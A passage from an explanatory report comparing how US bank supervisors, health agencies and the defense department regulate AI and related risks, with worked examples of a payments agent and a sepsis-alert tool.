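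On April 17, 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the earlier guidance (OCC, 2026). The Fed issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew a handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models (OCC, *Bulletin 2026-13*, 2026). RiskTemplate describes the new guidance as principles that banks apply according to their size and complexity, and reports that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI and promised separate guidance on them "in the near future".

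The change left the FS AI RMF out of date in one respect within two months, because CRI had listed SR 11-7 among its references. The objectives still stand, but a bank that looks up the supervisory expectation behind one of them may now find a rescinded document.

There was a reasonable case for dropping the old text, which was written for models that always give the same output for the same input. Validating a chatbot by the same steps makes little sense. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts this but argues that the danger lies in removing the framework without a replacement. For almost seven months, national banks had no federal supervisory text written for their generative systems, though examiners kept asking about them.

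### The states' playbook

State supervisors addressed part of that gap. On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a resource to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and licensed nonbank companies, according to the Targeted News Service. Including nonbanks matters because many lenders and payment firms hold state licenses and have no federal bank examiner.

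Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the playbook contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the playbook is the text with the widest reach by number of institutions. Most of those banks are small, and each also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

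PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by mid-November, state regulators were moving AI oversight into routine examinations and giving banks clearer expectations for documenting how they use AI. In about two months, a resource for examiners had become an expectation of banks.

### The Comptroller's framework

The OCC issued its own framework on November 4, as Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC is a bureau of the Treasury, which had released the industry's framework nine months earlier, but it organized its text differently. In place of NIST's four functions, the OCC groups 16 components under six "pillars":

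| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the system to do | Permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human review, model risk, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance, human review, performance monitoring, reporting |
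| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls keep working | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

Human review and cybersecurity each appear twice. The OCC intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the rest.

The OCC told its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a chatbot gives a customer false information about a loan, that is a compliance risk to which AI contributed, and the bank should manage it like other compliance risks. A bank also does not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning a statement of how much AI risk it is willing to accept. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no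 supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it.

The OCC adds what it calls an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier depends on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the software, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication does not decide the tier. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, and how broad the software's permissions are.

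The OCC's factors measure danger better than the industry's adoption stages because they apply to one use at a time. A large bank at the Embedded stage faces all 230 objectives and cannot tell from its stage alone which of its hundreds of AI tools deserve the most work. The stages have an advantage for small banks, though, because they produce a definite list, while two examiners could weigh the OCC's factors differently.

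### One agent, four texts

To see the differences, suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent from an outside developer and puts it in its phone app. The agent answers questions, moves money between a customer's accounts, and pays other people when a customer asks it to. It handles 10,000 transfers a day.

Under the FS AI RMF, the bank cannot be at the Initial or Minimal stage, because the agent deals with customers and handles their account data. It is at either Evolving, with 193 objectives, or Embedded, with 230, depending on whether carrying out a payment counts as an autonomous decision. Under GV-1.1.1, it would have to build payments law into the agent's procedures. For example, federal law requires banks to investigate errors that customers report in electronic transfers, so staff would need records of what the customer asked for and what the agent did.

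SR 26-2 does not cover a software agent that requests payments, but it does apply to an ordinary statistical model that scores each transfer for fraud before the money leaves. A bank using both would validate the fraud model under SR 26-2 and look elsewhere for advice about the agent.

At a state-chartered bank, a state examiner can use the playbook's questions and document requests and place the agent in a risk tier. At a national bank, the examiner can use the OCC's framework, which includes an example close to this product. In that example, a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

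The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. At one minute per transfer, approving all 10,000 would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If only 3% of the transfers go to recipients the customer has never paid before, approving just those would take five hours. The bank could defend approving only those in advance and monitoring the rest, because a transfer between a customer's own accounts is easy to undo and a payment to a stranger often is not.

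The bank would also need to watch for rare errors. An agent that makes 10,000 transfers a day and gets 99.9% of them right still gets ten wrong. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's monitoring component covers both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm.

| Text | Who works from it | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| FS AI RMF | The bank | 193 or 230 objectives, set by the bank's overall use of AI |
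| SR 26-2 | Banks and federal examiners | Nothing, except for conventional models the agent relies on |
| State playbook | State examiners | Questions, document requests and a risk tier |
| Bulletin 2026-54 | OCC examiners | Closer attention, because the agent can start payments |

The industry's framework and the OCC's largely agree on substance. Both lead to heavier controls for an agent that moves customers' money than for a drafting tool, and both place AI risk within the bank's existing risk management.

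Vocabulary and structure have diverged within the same year. The OCC attached its own glossary and writes "super intelligence" where the FS AI RMF and the state supervisors write "artificial intelligence". Where the two glossaries define a term differently, a national bank will have to choose one definition for its policies. The AI RMF covers suppliers under Govern and Manage, while the OCC covers them under Assurance, so a bank will file the developer's contract under different headings for different readers.

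A crosswalk can address most of these problems, but evidence is harder. Neither the OCC's framework nor CRI's requires examiners to accept a completed set of control objectives in place of answers to their own questions. By contrast, New York's financial regulator did recognize the industry's Profile for two sections of its rule. A bank that has documented all 230 objectives should find most answers quickly, but it will still have to respond to each examiner separately.

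### The same agent abroad

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under the proposal, a firm lists its uses of AI, including generative systems and agents, and rates each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The money-moving agent would rate high on impact. As with the OCC, the rating applies to the individual use. KPMG lists the Singapore guidelines among the sources of the FS AI RMF, the industry's framework. The Authority supervises Singapore's whole financial sector, so there are fewer interpretations to reconcile.

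The European Union's AI Act leads to nearly the reverse of the OCC's outcome. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not making payments or answering customers. The agent would therefore face mainly transparency duties, while a simple credit-scoring system could face the full set of high-risk rules. EU law on payments and digital resilience still applies to the agent's payments, whether or not AI is involved.

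The European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. The Act already allows for some of the overlap, since a bank that follows existing rules on internal governance counts as meeting most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system. American banks are asking their supervisors for the same kind of recognition.

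The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Cyber Risk Institute agreed with the board about the benefits of AI and asked it to stress that advanced models make attacks easier to mount and leave banks less time to fix weaknesses.

### Will examiners turn it into a checklist?

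A contributor to American Banker expects the new model guidance, SR 26-2, to carry more weight than the label "guidance" suggests. Regulators also issued SR 11-7 as guidance, but GAO concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The contributor thinks SR 26-2 will repeat this pattern and predicts that examiners will keep asking about the systems it leaves out.

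In June, before the OCC had an AI framework, The Daily Record (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks, during routine examinations, to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Three people familiar with the matter described detailed questions about suppliers, client data and "kill switches". The Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that banks typically comply closely with guidance like the OCC's framework, even though it is not binding.

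Model validation shows how guidance can come to be treated as a requirement without anyone deciding that it should be. Some community banks came to believe that they had to validate their models every year. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC eventually corrected that reading and promised that examiners would not criticize a bank solely for how often it validated its models. The FS AI RMF gives examiners far more to work with, since its reference guide pairs each objective with sample evidence, and an examiner short of time could easily ask for those samples.

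Federal policy is currently moving toward less strict bank supervision. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). Federal regulators have also made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate formal criticism. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged them to remove those limits because of threats from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can already do a good deal with their existing tools.

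State officials are less inclined to wait. In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system and urged it to take the opposite approach from the federal banking agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicts in its note *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* that state regulators will treat the industry's framework as a guide to emerging best practice.

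If the 230 objectives become a checklist, it will therefore probably happen first at state-chartered banks. These are mostly smaller institutions, which have the fewest people to collect the evidence and the most to lose from placing themselves one stage too high.

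## Health care: separate rules for devices, records and hospitals

Health care has no single counterpart to the banks' framework, because Congress and the states divided authority over medicine by product and setting long before hospitals used AI. A bank examiner can ask about every AI system a bank uses, but no one has the same authority over a hospital.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device can go on sale, but it does not regulate how doctors practice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets standards for certified patient-record software. The Office for Civil Rights enforces privacy and discrimination rules, and under the 2021 security law it gives hospitals credit for recognized security practices. All three belong to the federal health department (HHS). States license doctors and nurses, and the Joint Commission,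 a private nonprofit, accredits most American hospitals.

Banks wrote a shared profile because several supervisors were asking each bank similar questions. In health care, FDA questions the device maker, ONC questions the record software company, and the Joint Commission questions the hospital, so the organizations being questioned have little to gain from writing a shared profile.

| Route | Who complies | What they have to show | Link to the AI RMF |
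|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Makers of AI that counts as a device | Test results before sale | No formal role |
| ONC certification (AI provisions end December 28, 2026) | Developers of certified record software | A description of each predictive tool and a summary of how they manage its risks | ONC drafted it to be consistent with the AI RMF but did not require its use |
| Federal civil rights rule | Hospitals and others that take federal health funds | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use | Names no framework |
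| Joint Commission certification | Hospitals that volunteer | Policies, local testing and monitoring | Indirect, through its partner's earlier work |
| Texas AI law | Health care providers, among others | Disclosure to patients | Following NIST's generative AI profile can support a legal defense |

### When software counts as a device

By mid-2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. The maker usually must show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rule for manufacturers has incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, so the general framework that matters most to device makers comes from ISO, not NIST.

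A lot of hospital software never goes through this review. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software out of the legal definition of a device. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), go through the test. To escape device rules, software has to meet all four criteria:

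- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

FDA's interpretation of these criteria has shifted. Critics of its 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions that were not in the law. FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and will now regulate some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment less strictly, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). On January 7, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically, as Sheppard Mullin's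 *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) notes. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner presented the revised guidance as a way to promote AI, but the text never specifically mentions AI, so it has no link to the AI RMF either.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for AI to meet. A doctor can check a warning about two drugs by looking them up. A risk score that a model computes from 80 measurements is harder to check, especially if the doctor has a few minutes to act on it. Developers are the first to judge whether their product meets the criterion, and two companies with nearly identical tools can reach different answers.

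### Changes agreed in advance

Device review works best for a product that stays the same, but developers often retrain AI models on newer data. Since December 2022, FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, their risks and benefits, and the tests each change must pass. If a later change stays within the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

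Suppose a maker plans to retrain a model every year. The plan might let it release the new version only if the model still catches at least 80% of cases in a fixed set of test records and raises no more false alarms than before. The maker could not release a version that catches 78% without a new review. Bank supervisors have no similar arrangement because they review how a bank manages its models and do not approve the models before use.

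The plan settles the matter only between the maker and FDA. A hospital that tested an earlier version on its own patients still has to check whether the new version works as well for them.

FDA has not yet decided how to handle generative AI. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18 that asked for views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach but wants FDA to refine it and exclude software that is not legally a device.

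These two measures are close to the factors the OCC uses to tier banks' AI, which are what could go wrong and how much authority the software has. A company that sells agents to both industries could therefore reuse much of its risk analysis, even though neither regulator adopted the AI RMF's structure. FDA's version could still change a great deal. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

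### A label for predictive tools

ONC came closest to turning the AI RMF into a health care rule. Its certification program is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for sharing records. From January 1, 2025, a company whose certified product included a predictive tool had to give hospitals a plain-language description of the tool, which people in the field call a "model card" or compare to a nutrition label. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists what the description must include.

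| Subject | Items | Items a developer could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Purpose, users and intended patients | 4 | 0 |
| Warnings and known limits | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to ensure fairness | 2 | 0 |
| Validation on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring after installation | 4 | 2 |
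| Updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The last column shows how limited the label was. A company that had never tested its tool outside the hospital where it was developed could state that the information was unavailable and keep its certificate. ONC later let developers enter "Unknown" for other items if they had first made a serious effort to find out. ONC did not require any particular measure of accuracy or fairness, so hospitals could not always compare two labels directly.

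Companies also had to analyze and reduce each tool's risks. ONC named eight characteristics to consider: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. These cover nearly all of NIST's list but leave out accountability and transparency, though the label itself provided some transparency. ONC mentioned the AI RMF as one possible method but did not require any particular one. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the agency drafted this provision to be consistent with NIST's framework.

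The duty covered only tools that the company supplied. If a hospital built its own model or bought one elsewhere, the record software had to provide fields for the same information, but nobody had to fill them in.

### Why ONC removed it

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and the whole AI label. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. ONC still dropped the AI label, the risk management duty and the duty to keep both up to date, as Pennic (2026) describes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The changes take effect on December 28, just under two years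 after the label became mandatory.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, summarizes ONC's reasons for removing the labels: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the civil rights rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the labels were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not for bedside clinicians.

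The commenters have the stronger argument. Evidence that clinicians ignored the labels supports taking them off clinicians' screens, but it is a poor reason to stop requiring developers to write them. Similarly, few patients read a drug's safety file, but a hospital pharmacist may. ONC's point about FDA is also weaker than it looks, because FDA device review doesn't cover many of the predictive tools in record software.

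HHS expects the rule's changes together to save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. That total does not show what the label cost, and it leaves out any new work for hospitals. If 300 hospitals each write their own questions into a contract with the same software company, the company may have to answer 300 questionnaires instead of writing one label. Developers may keep the labels they have already written, which would avoid much of this work. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record software companies, welcomed several of the rule's changes but did not single out the change to the label.

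The decision also fits poorly with the feedback HHS had received. The department asked for comments on AI in clinical care at about the same time as it proposed the rule, according to National Law Review. In June 2026, officials reported that the sector wanted coordination across agencies, support with governance and help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later, ONC withdrew the one federal document that gave hospitals standard information for evaluating such tools.

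Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide in advance whether certain treatments qualify for payment, shows why records of this kind matter. In Texas, according to records that Nonalgorithmic cites, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Those cases are not necessarily errors, because an AI might properly pass every doubtful request to a person, but nobody could check without a log of both decisions.

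### Guidance and a certificate for hospitals

Private organizations have done more than federal agencies to tell hospitals how to govern AI. In June 2025, the Joint Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, summarizes the nonbinding guidance that followed in September. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. In June 2026, CHAI published detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification.

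The standards for the certificate fall into five areas, according to Coronis Health's *New Joint Commission AI Certification*, a vendor's blog post:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating performance
- transparency and training

These resemble the AI RMF in content but are not organized by its four functions. CHAI is the link between them, since its 2023 blueprint for trustworthy AI in health care built on NIST's framework. A hospital that had already organized its work under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage would need a crosswalk to apply them.

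The certificate covers the organization. The program does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026), so a certified hospital could still run a poor model, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001.

The Joint Commission and CHAI wanted their guidance to suit health systems of every size, so hospitals can interpret it flexibly and fit it into existing processes, according to HIT Consultant (2025). This makes it easier for a small hospital to start, but two certificates may represent very different amounts of testing. The partners expected to reach more than 80% of American health care organizations, but that figure describes the Joint Commission's customers, not how many will seek the certificate.

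The Joint Commission's AI certificate is optional, but some of its standards could become mandatory in practice. Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment. If the Joint Commission moved some of the AI standards into its ordinary accreditation, most hospitals would have to follow them without any agency writing a rule. So far, it has not tied accreditation to the certificate.

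### States: disclosure, bans and a staged trial

State laws mostly regulate particular uses of AI. California requires clinics to disclose when AI wrote a message to a patient about their care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. It also bars health insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary based on AI alone. Illinois prohibits AI from providing therapy. None of these laws depends on a risk framework, because each requires or prohibits a specific practice.

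Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, does refer to NIST. It requires health care providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care. A defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. As with state data breach laws, a hospital would learn whether its program was good enough only after something had gone wrong.

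Utah instead suspends some of its rules for companies that agree to conditions. Under such an arrangement, a state could, for example, let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A doctor would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 after they were issued, and then check a weekly sample. The AI could choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

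A trial like this would produce evidence that a written policy cannot provide, but 100 patients is a small number. If doctors found no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none among 500 patients, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. That may well be enough for acne creams, but a state that used the same numbers for blood thinners would be taking a much larger risk.

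### One sepsis tool, from developer to hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and every hour of delay in treatment matters. Many hospitals use a tool that reads patients' records and warns staff when the risk of sepsis rises. Suppose a developer builds such a tool, a health records company includes it in its software, and a Texas hospital switches it on.

The developer first has to decide whether the tool is a device. FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, and nurses who must act on an alert at once have little time to review its basis first. FDA authorized an AI tool for sepsis in 2024. But Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software, offered one of the most widely used sepsis models without FDA authorization.

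If every route applied, the tool would face these questions:

| Question | FDA | ONC label | Civil rights rule | Joint Commission certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for, and for which patients? | Yes | Yes | | |
| What data did it learn from? | Yes | Yes | | |
| How accurate is it? | In the developer's tests | In the developer's tests | | At this hospital |
| Does it treat some groups worse? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
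| Who watches it after installation? | Partly, through a change plan | Yes | | Yes |

Texas adds its disclosure to patients. Fairness comes up four times, accuracy three times, and the developer's basic description twice.

Some of this repetition is useful. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At a recommended setting, it raised an alert for 18% of all patients yet missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic has since revised the model, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures in 2021 would have badly overestimated how well it worked.

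A second accuracy test at the hospital therefore measures something different from the first. The developer's description of the training data, however, is the same for every customer, so a single document could serve FDA, the hospital and the certifier. ONC's label served as that document for tools in certified software. After December 28, the hospital has to obtain the description through its contract and get it again after each update.

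### Which hospitals can test

The best survey evidence on local testing comes from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025). Of 2,425 hospitals that answered a national survey in 2023, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from their record software company. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. More profitable hospitals and those in larger systems were more likely to test.

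ONC's analysis of the following year's survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, including 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% of independent ones. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and "tested" can mean anything from a full study to a quick spreadsheet check, so careful testing is probably less common than reported. Both surveys also predate the label, so they cannot show whether it helped.

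Money explains only part of the gap. To estimate what share of sepsis cases a tool catches, to within ten percentage points either way, a hospital needs about 85 cases if the true share is one-third. At Michigan about 7% of stays involved sepsis. Assuming the same rate elsewhere:

| | 30,000 stays a year | 800 stays a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases a year | 2,100 | 56 |
| Time to collect 85 cases | About 2 weeks | About 18 months |
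| Time to collect 85 cases in a group that makes up 10% of patients | About 5 months | About 15 years |

A small hospital cannot check its sepsis tool for bias on its own because it would replace the tool long before it had enough cases. Small hospitals that use the same software could pool their results, but someone would have to organize this. If a local testing requirement ignores this problem, small hospitals will document tests that are too small to detect bias, and only large hospitals will produce useful evidence.

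One prominent reform proposal would mostly help large hospitals. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework, between full device regulation and none, for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. Three experts backed the idea in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Academic medical centers have the patients and statisticians to test their own models. Most small hospitals buy their models, so they depend on what the seller is required to disclose.

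### Two laws on one device in Europe

The European Union starts from a simpler rule. Under EU device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organization that national authorities designate to assess products. The AI Act classifies AI devices that need this approval as high-risk, so both laws would cover the sepsis tool.

The two laws overlap on risk management, technical documents and monitoring after sale, so lawmakers let a maker keep one set of technical documents for both. The notified body also assesses both sets of requirements in the same procedure. American agencies have no comparable arrangement between FDA review and hospital certification. The European arrangement depends on having enough notified bodies that understand AI, and device makers were already complaining of long waits before the AI Act existed.

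The EU is now loosening the connection between the AI Act and medical device law. It is delaying the high-risk rules for devices until August 2028, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. The Act's detailed requirements would then no longer apply to devices directly, but the Commission could introduce similar ones later through device law. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the change.

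The proposal would leave device makers with one law to follow instead of two. It would also weaken safeguards in hospitals, because the AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign trained people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep their logs for at least six months. Device law mainly covers manufacturers. Unless the Commission added those duties to it, a European hospital would be in much the same position as an American one after December 28, using a tool that somebody else has assessed, with no AI-specific duty to check how it performs on the hospital's own patients.

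## Defense: contract requirements in place of voluntary adoption

A weapons supplier answers mainly to its customer, while a hospital answers to several authorities, each with power over part of its work. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, relies on about 200,000 private companies. The department can make a NIST document that is voluntary elsewhere binding by naming it in a contract clause, and it can require contractors to pass the clause on to their subcontractors. Companies can turn down the work, but many would lose their main customer.

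The defense department has more combined control over vocabulary, requirements and evidence than any bank or health regulator. But it also wants weapons quickly and from many suppliers, which gives it a reason to loosen its contract conditions.

### From a promise to a score

The NIST catalog for contractors, SP 800-171, contains 110 security requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings. A contract clause gave defense suppliers until the end of 2017 to meet them. At first the Defense Department mostly relied on suppliers' own claims that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general examined nine contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements, including multifactor login.

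In late 2020 the department began asking contractors for a score. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. It loses five points if it has no multifactor login and three if it uses multifactor login only for remote and privileged users. This scale measures partial compliance, unlike the CSF outcome on authentication and the CRI Profile's statement.

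Companies still calculated the score themselves. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in 2021. Its consultant later calculated a score of −142, but the company did not correct its report for almost a year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a federal fraud case.

### Three levels of certification

In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020, Congress ordered a consistent cybersecurity framework for defense suppliers. The Defense Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mainly checks whether suppliers meet existing security requirements and adds few new ones. The original design had five levels, which the department cut to three after complaints about cost and complexity, according to its October 2024 announcement of the final rule.

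| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programs | 110 plus 24 | The department, every three years |

Companies at every level also confirm each year that they still comply.

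The requirement entered contracts on November 10, 2025, nearly six years after Congress asked for a framework. The department planned to phase it in over three years, starting with self-assessments. Outside assessments would follow for Level 2 in November 2026 and for Level 3 in November 2027, and the requirement would apply in full in November 2028.

Writing a general text into contracts also ties contractors to one version of it. In May 2024, NIST replaced the second revision of SP 800-171 with a third, which has 97 requirements and leaves some values for agencies to fill in. The department kept its contractors on the second revision, so the sector with the strictest enforcement uses an edition that NIST has withdrawn.

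### Two estimates of the cost

The department's estimates are in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program; Final Rule* (2024). They range from $4,042 for a larger company's self-assessment at Level 1 to $117,768 for its outside assessment at Level 2. The SBA (2026), the federal agency for small business, arrived at much higher figures for small firms:

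| Small firm at Level 2 | Department's estimate | SBA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | $37,196 | $388,600 |
| Outside assessment | $104,670 | $593,800 |
| Extra cost of the outside assessment | $67,474 | $205,200 |

The department left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors were already obligated to meet them, while the SBA estimated total compliance costs. The department's approach is right for judging the added cost of certification, but a small machine shop that is only now starting on the requirements has to pay the full amount.

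The SBA's figures suggest that the outside assessment accounts for about a third of that total, if firms of both kinds need the same underlying work. Dropping the assessment would leave the other two-thirds. The SBA did not break down the $388,600 in its announcement, so it is hard to tell how much is for security measures and how much is for paperwork.

The program also had too few assessors. The department expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside assessment at Level 2, but by December 2025 the program had authorized 92 firms to carry out these assessments. To assess every company over a three-year cycle, each firm would have had to complete about 280 assessments a year, more than one every working day. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the program needed thousands of assessors. GAO found that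 the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. Department leaders could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would undermine the program's purpose.

The department's own staff weren't ready either. Program managers choose the CMMC level each contract requires, and the CMMC office wanted about 113,000 acquisition staff to take an introductory course. By September 2025, 267 had finished it.

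### The suspension

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the outside assessments that were to begin four months later. It also gave a task force 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", according to the law firm McGuireWoods' note *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, cited prohibitive costs for small businesses and the need to increase weapons production. That month the Department of War (2026) issued a temporary change to its contract rules that cited the suspension.

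Contractors still have to meet SP 800-171. The department is checking compliance through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). It is therefore again relying mostly on contractors' own scores, the kind of evidence that proved unreliable in the MORSECORP case.

The task force received more than 1,100 responses, and Davies told a conference that over half favored the pause. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts. Other contractors complained that government offices mark CUI inconsistently, so a supplier may not know which files the rules cover. Assessing contractors cannot fix this problem because the inconsistent marking comes from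 the government.

Assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that suppliers were following the rules. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who performed the duties of chief information officer before Davies, opposed loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits assessors, defended the program but supported cutting "duplicative documentation" and inconsistent interpretations. Assessors interpreted the requirements differently even though defense has one buyer, one text and one accreditor.

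Surveys of contractors' readiness point in different directions:

- In annual surveys by the compliance company CyberSheath, the share of contractors that felt fully prepared fell from 8% in 2023 to 4% in 2024 and 1% in 2025.
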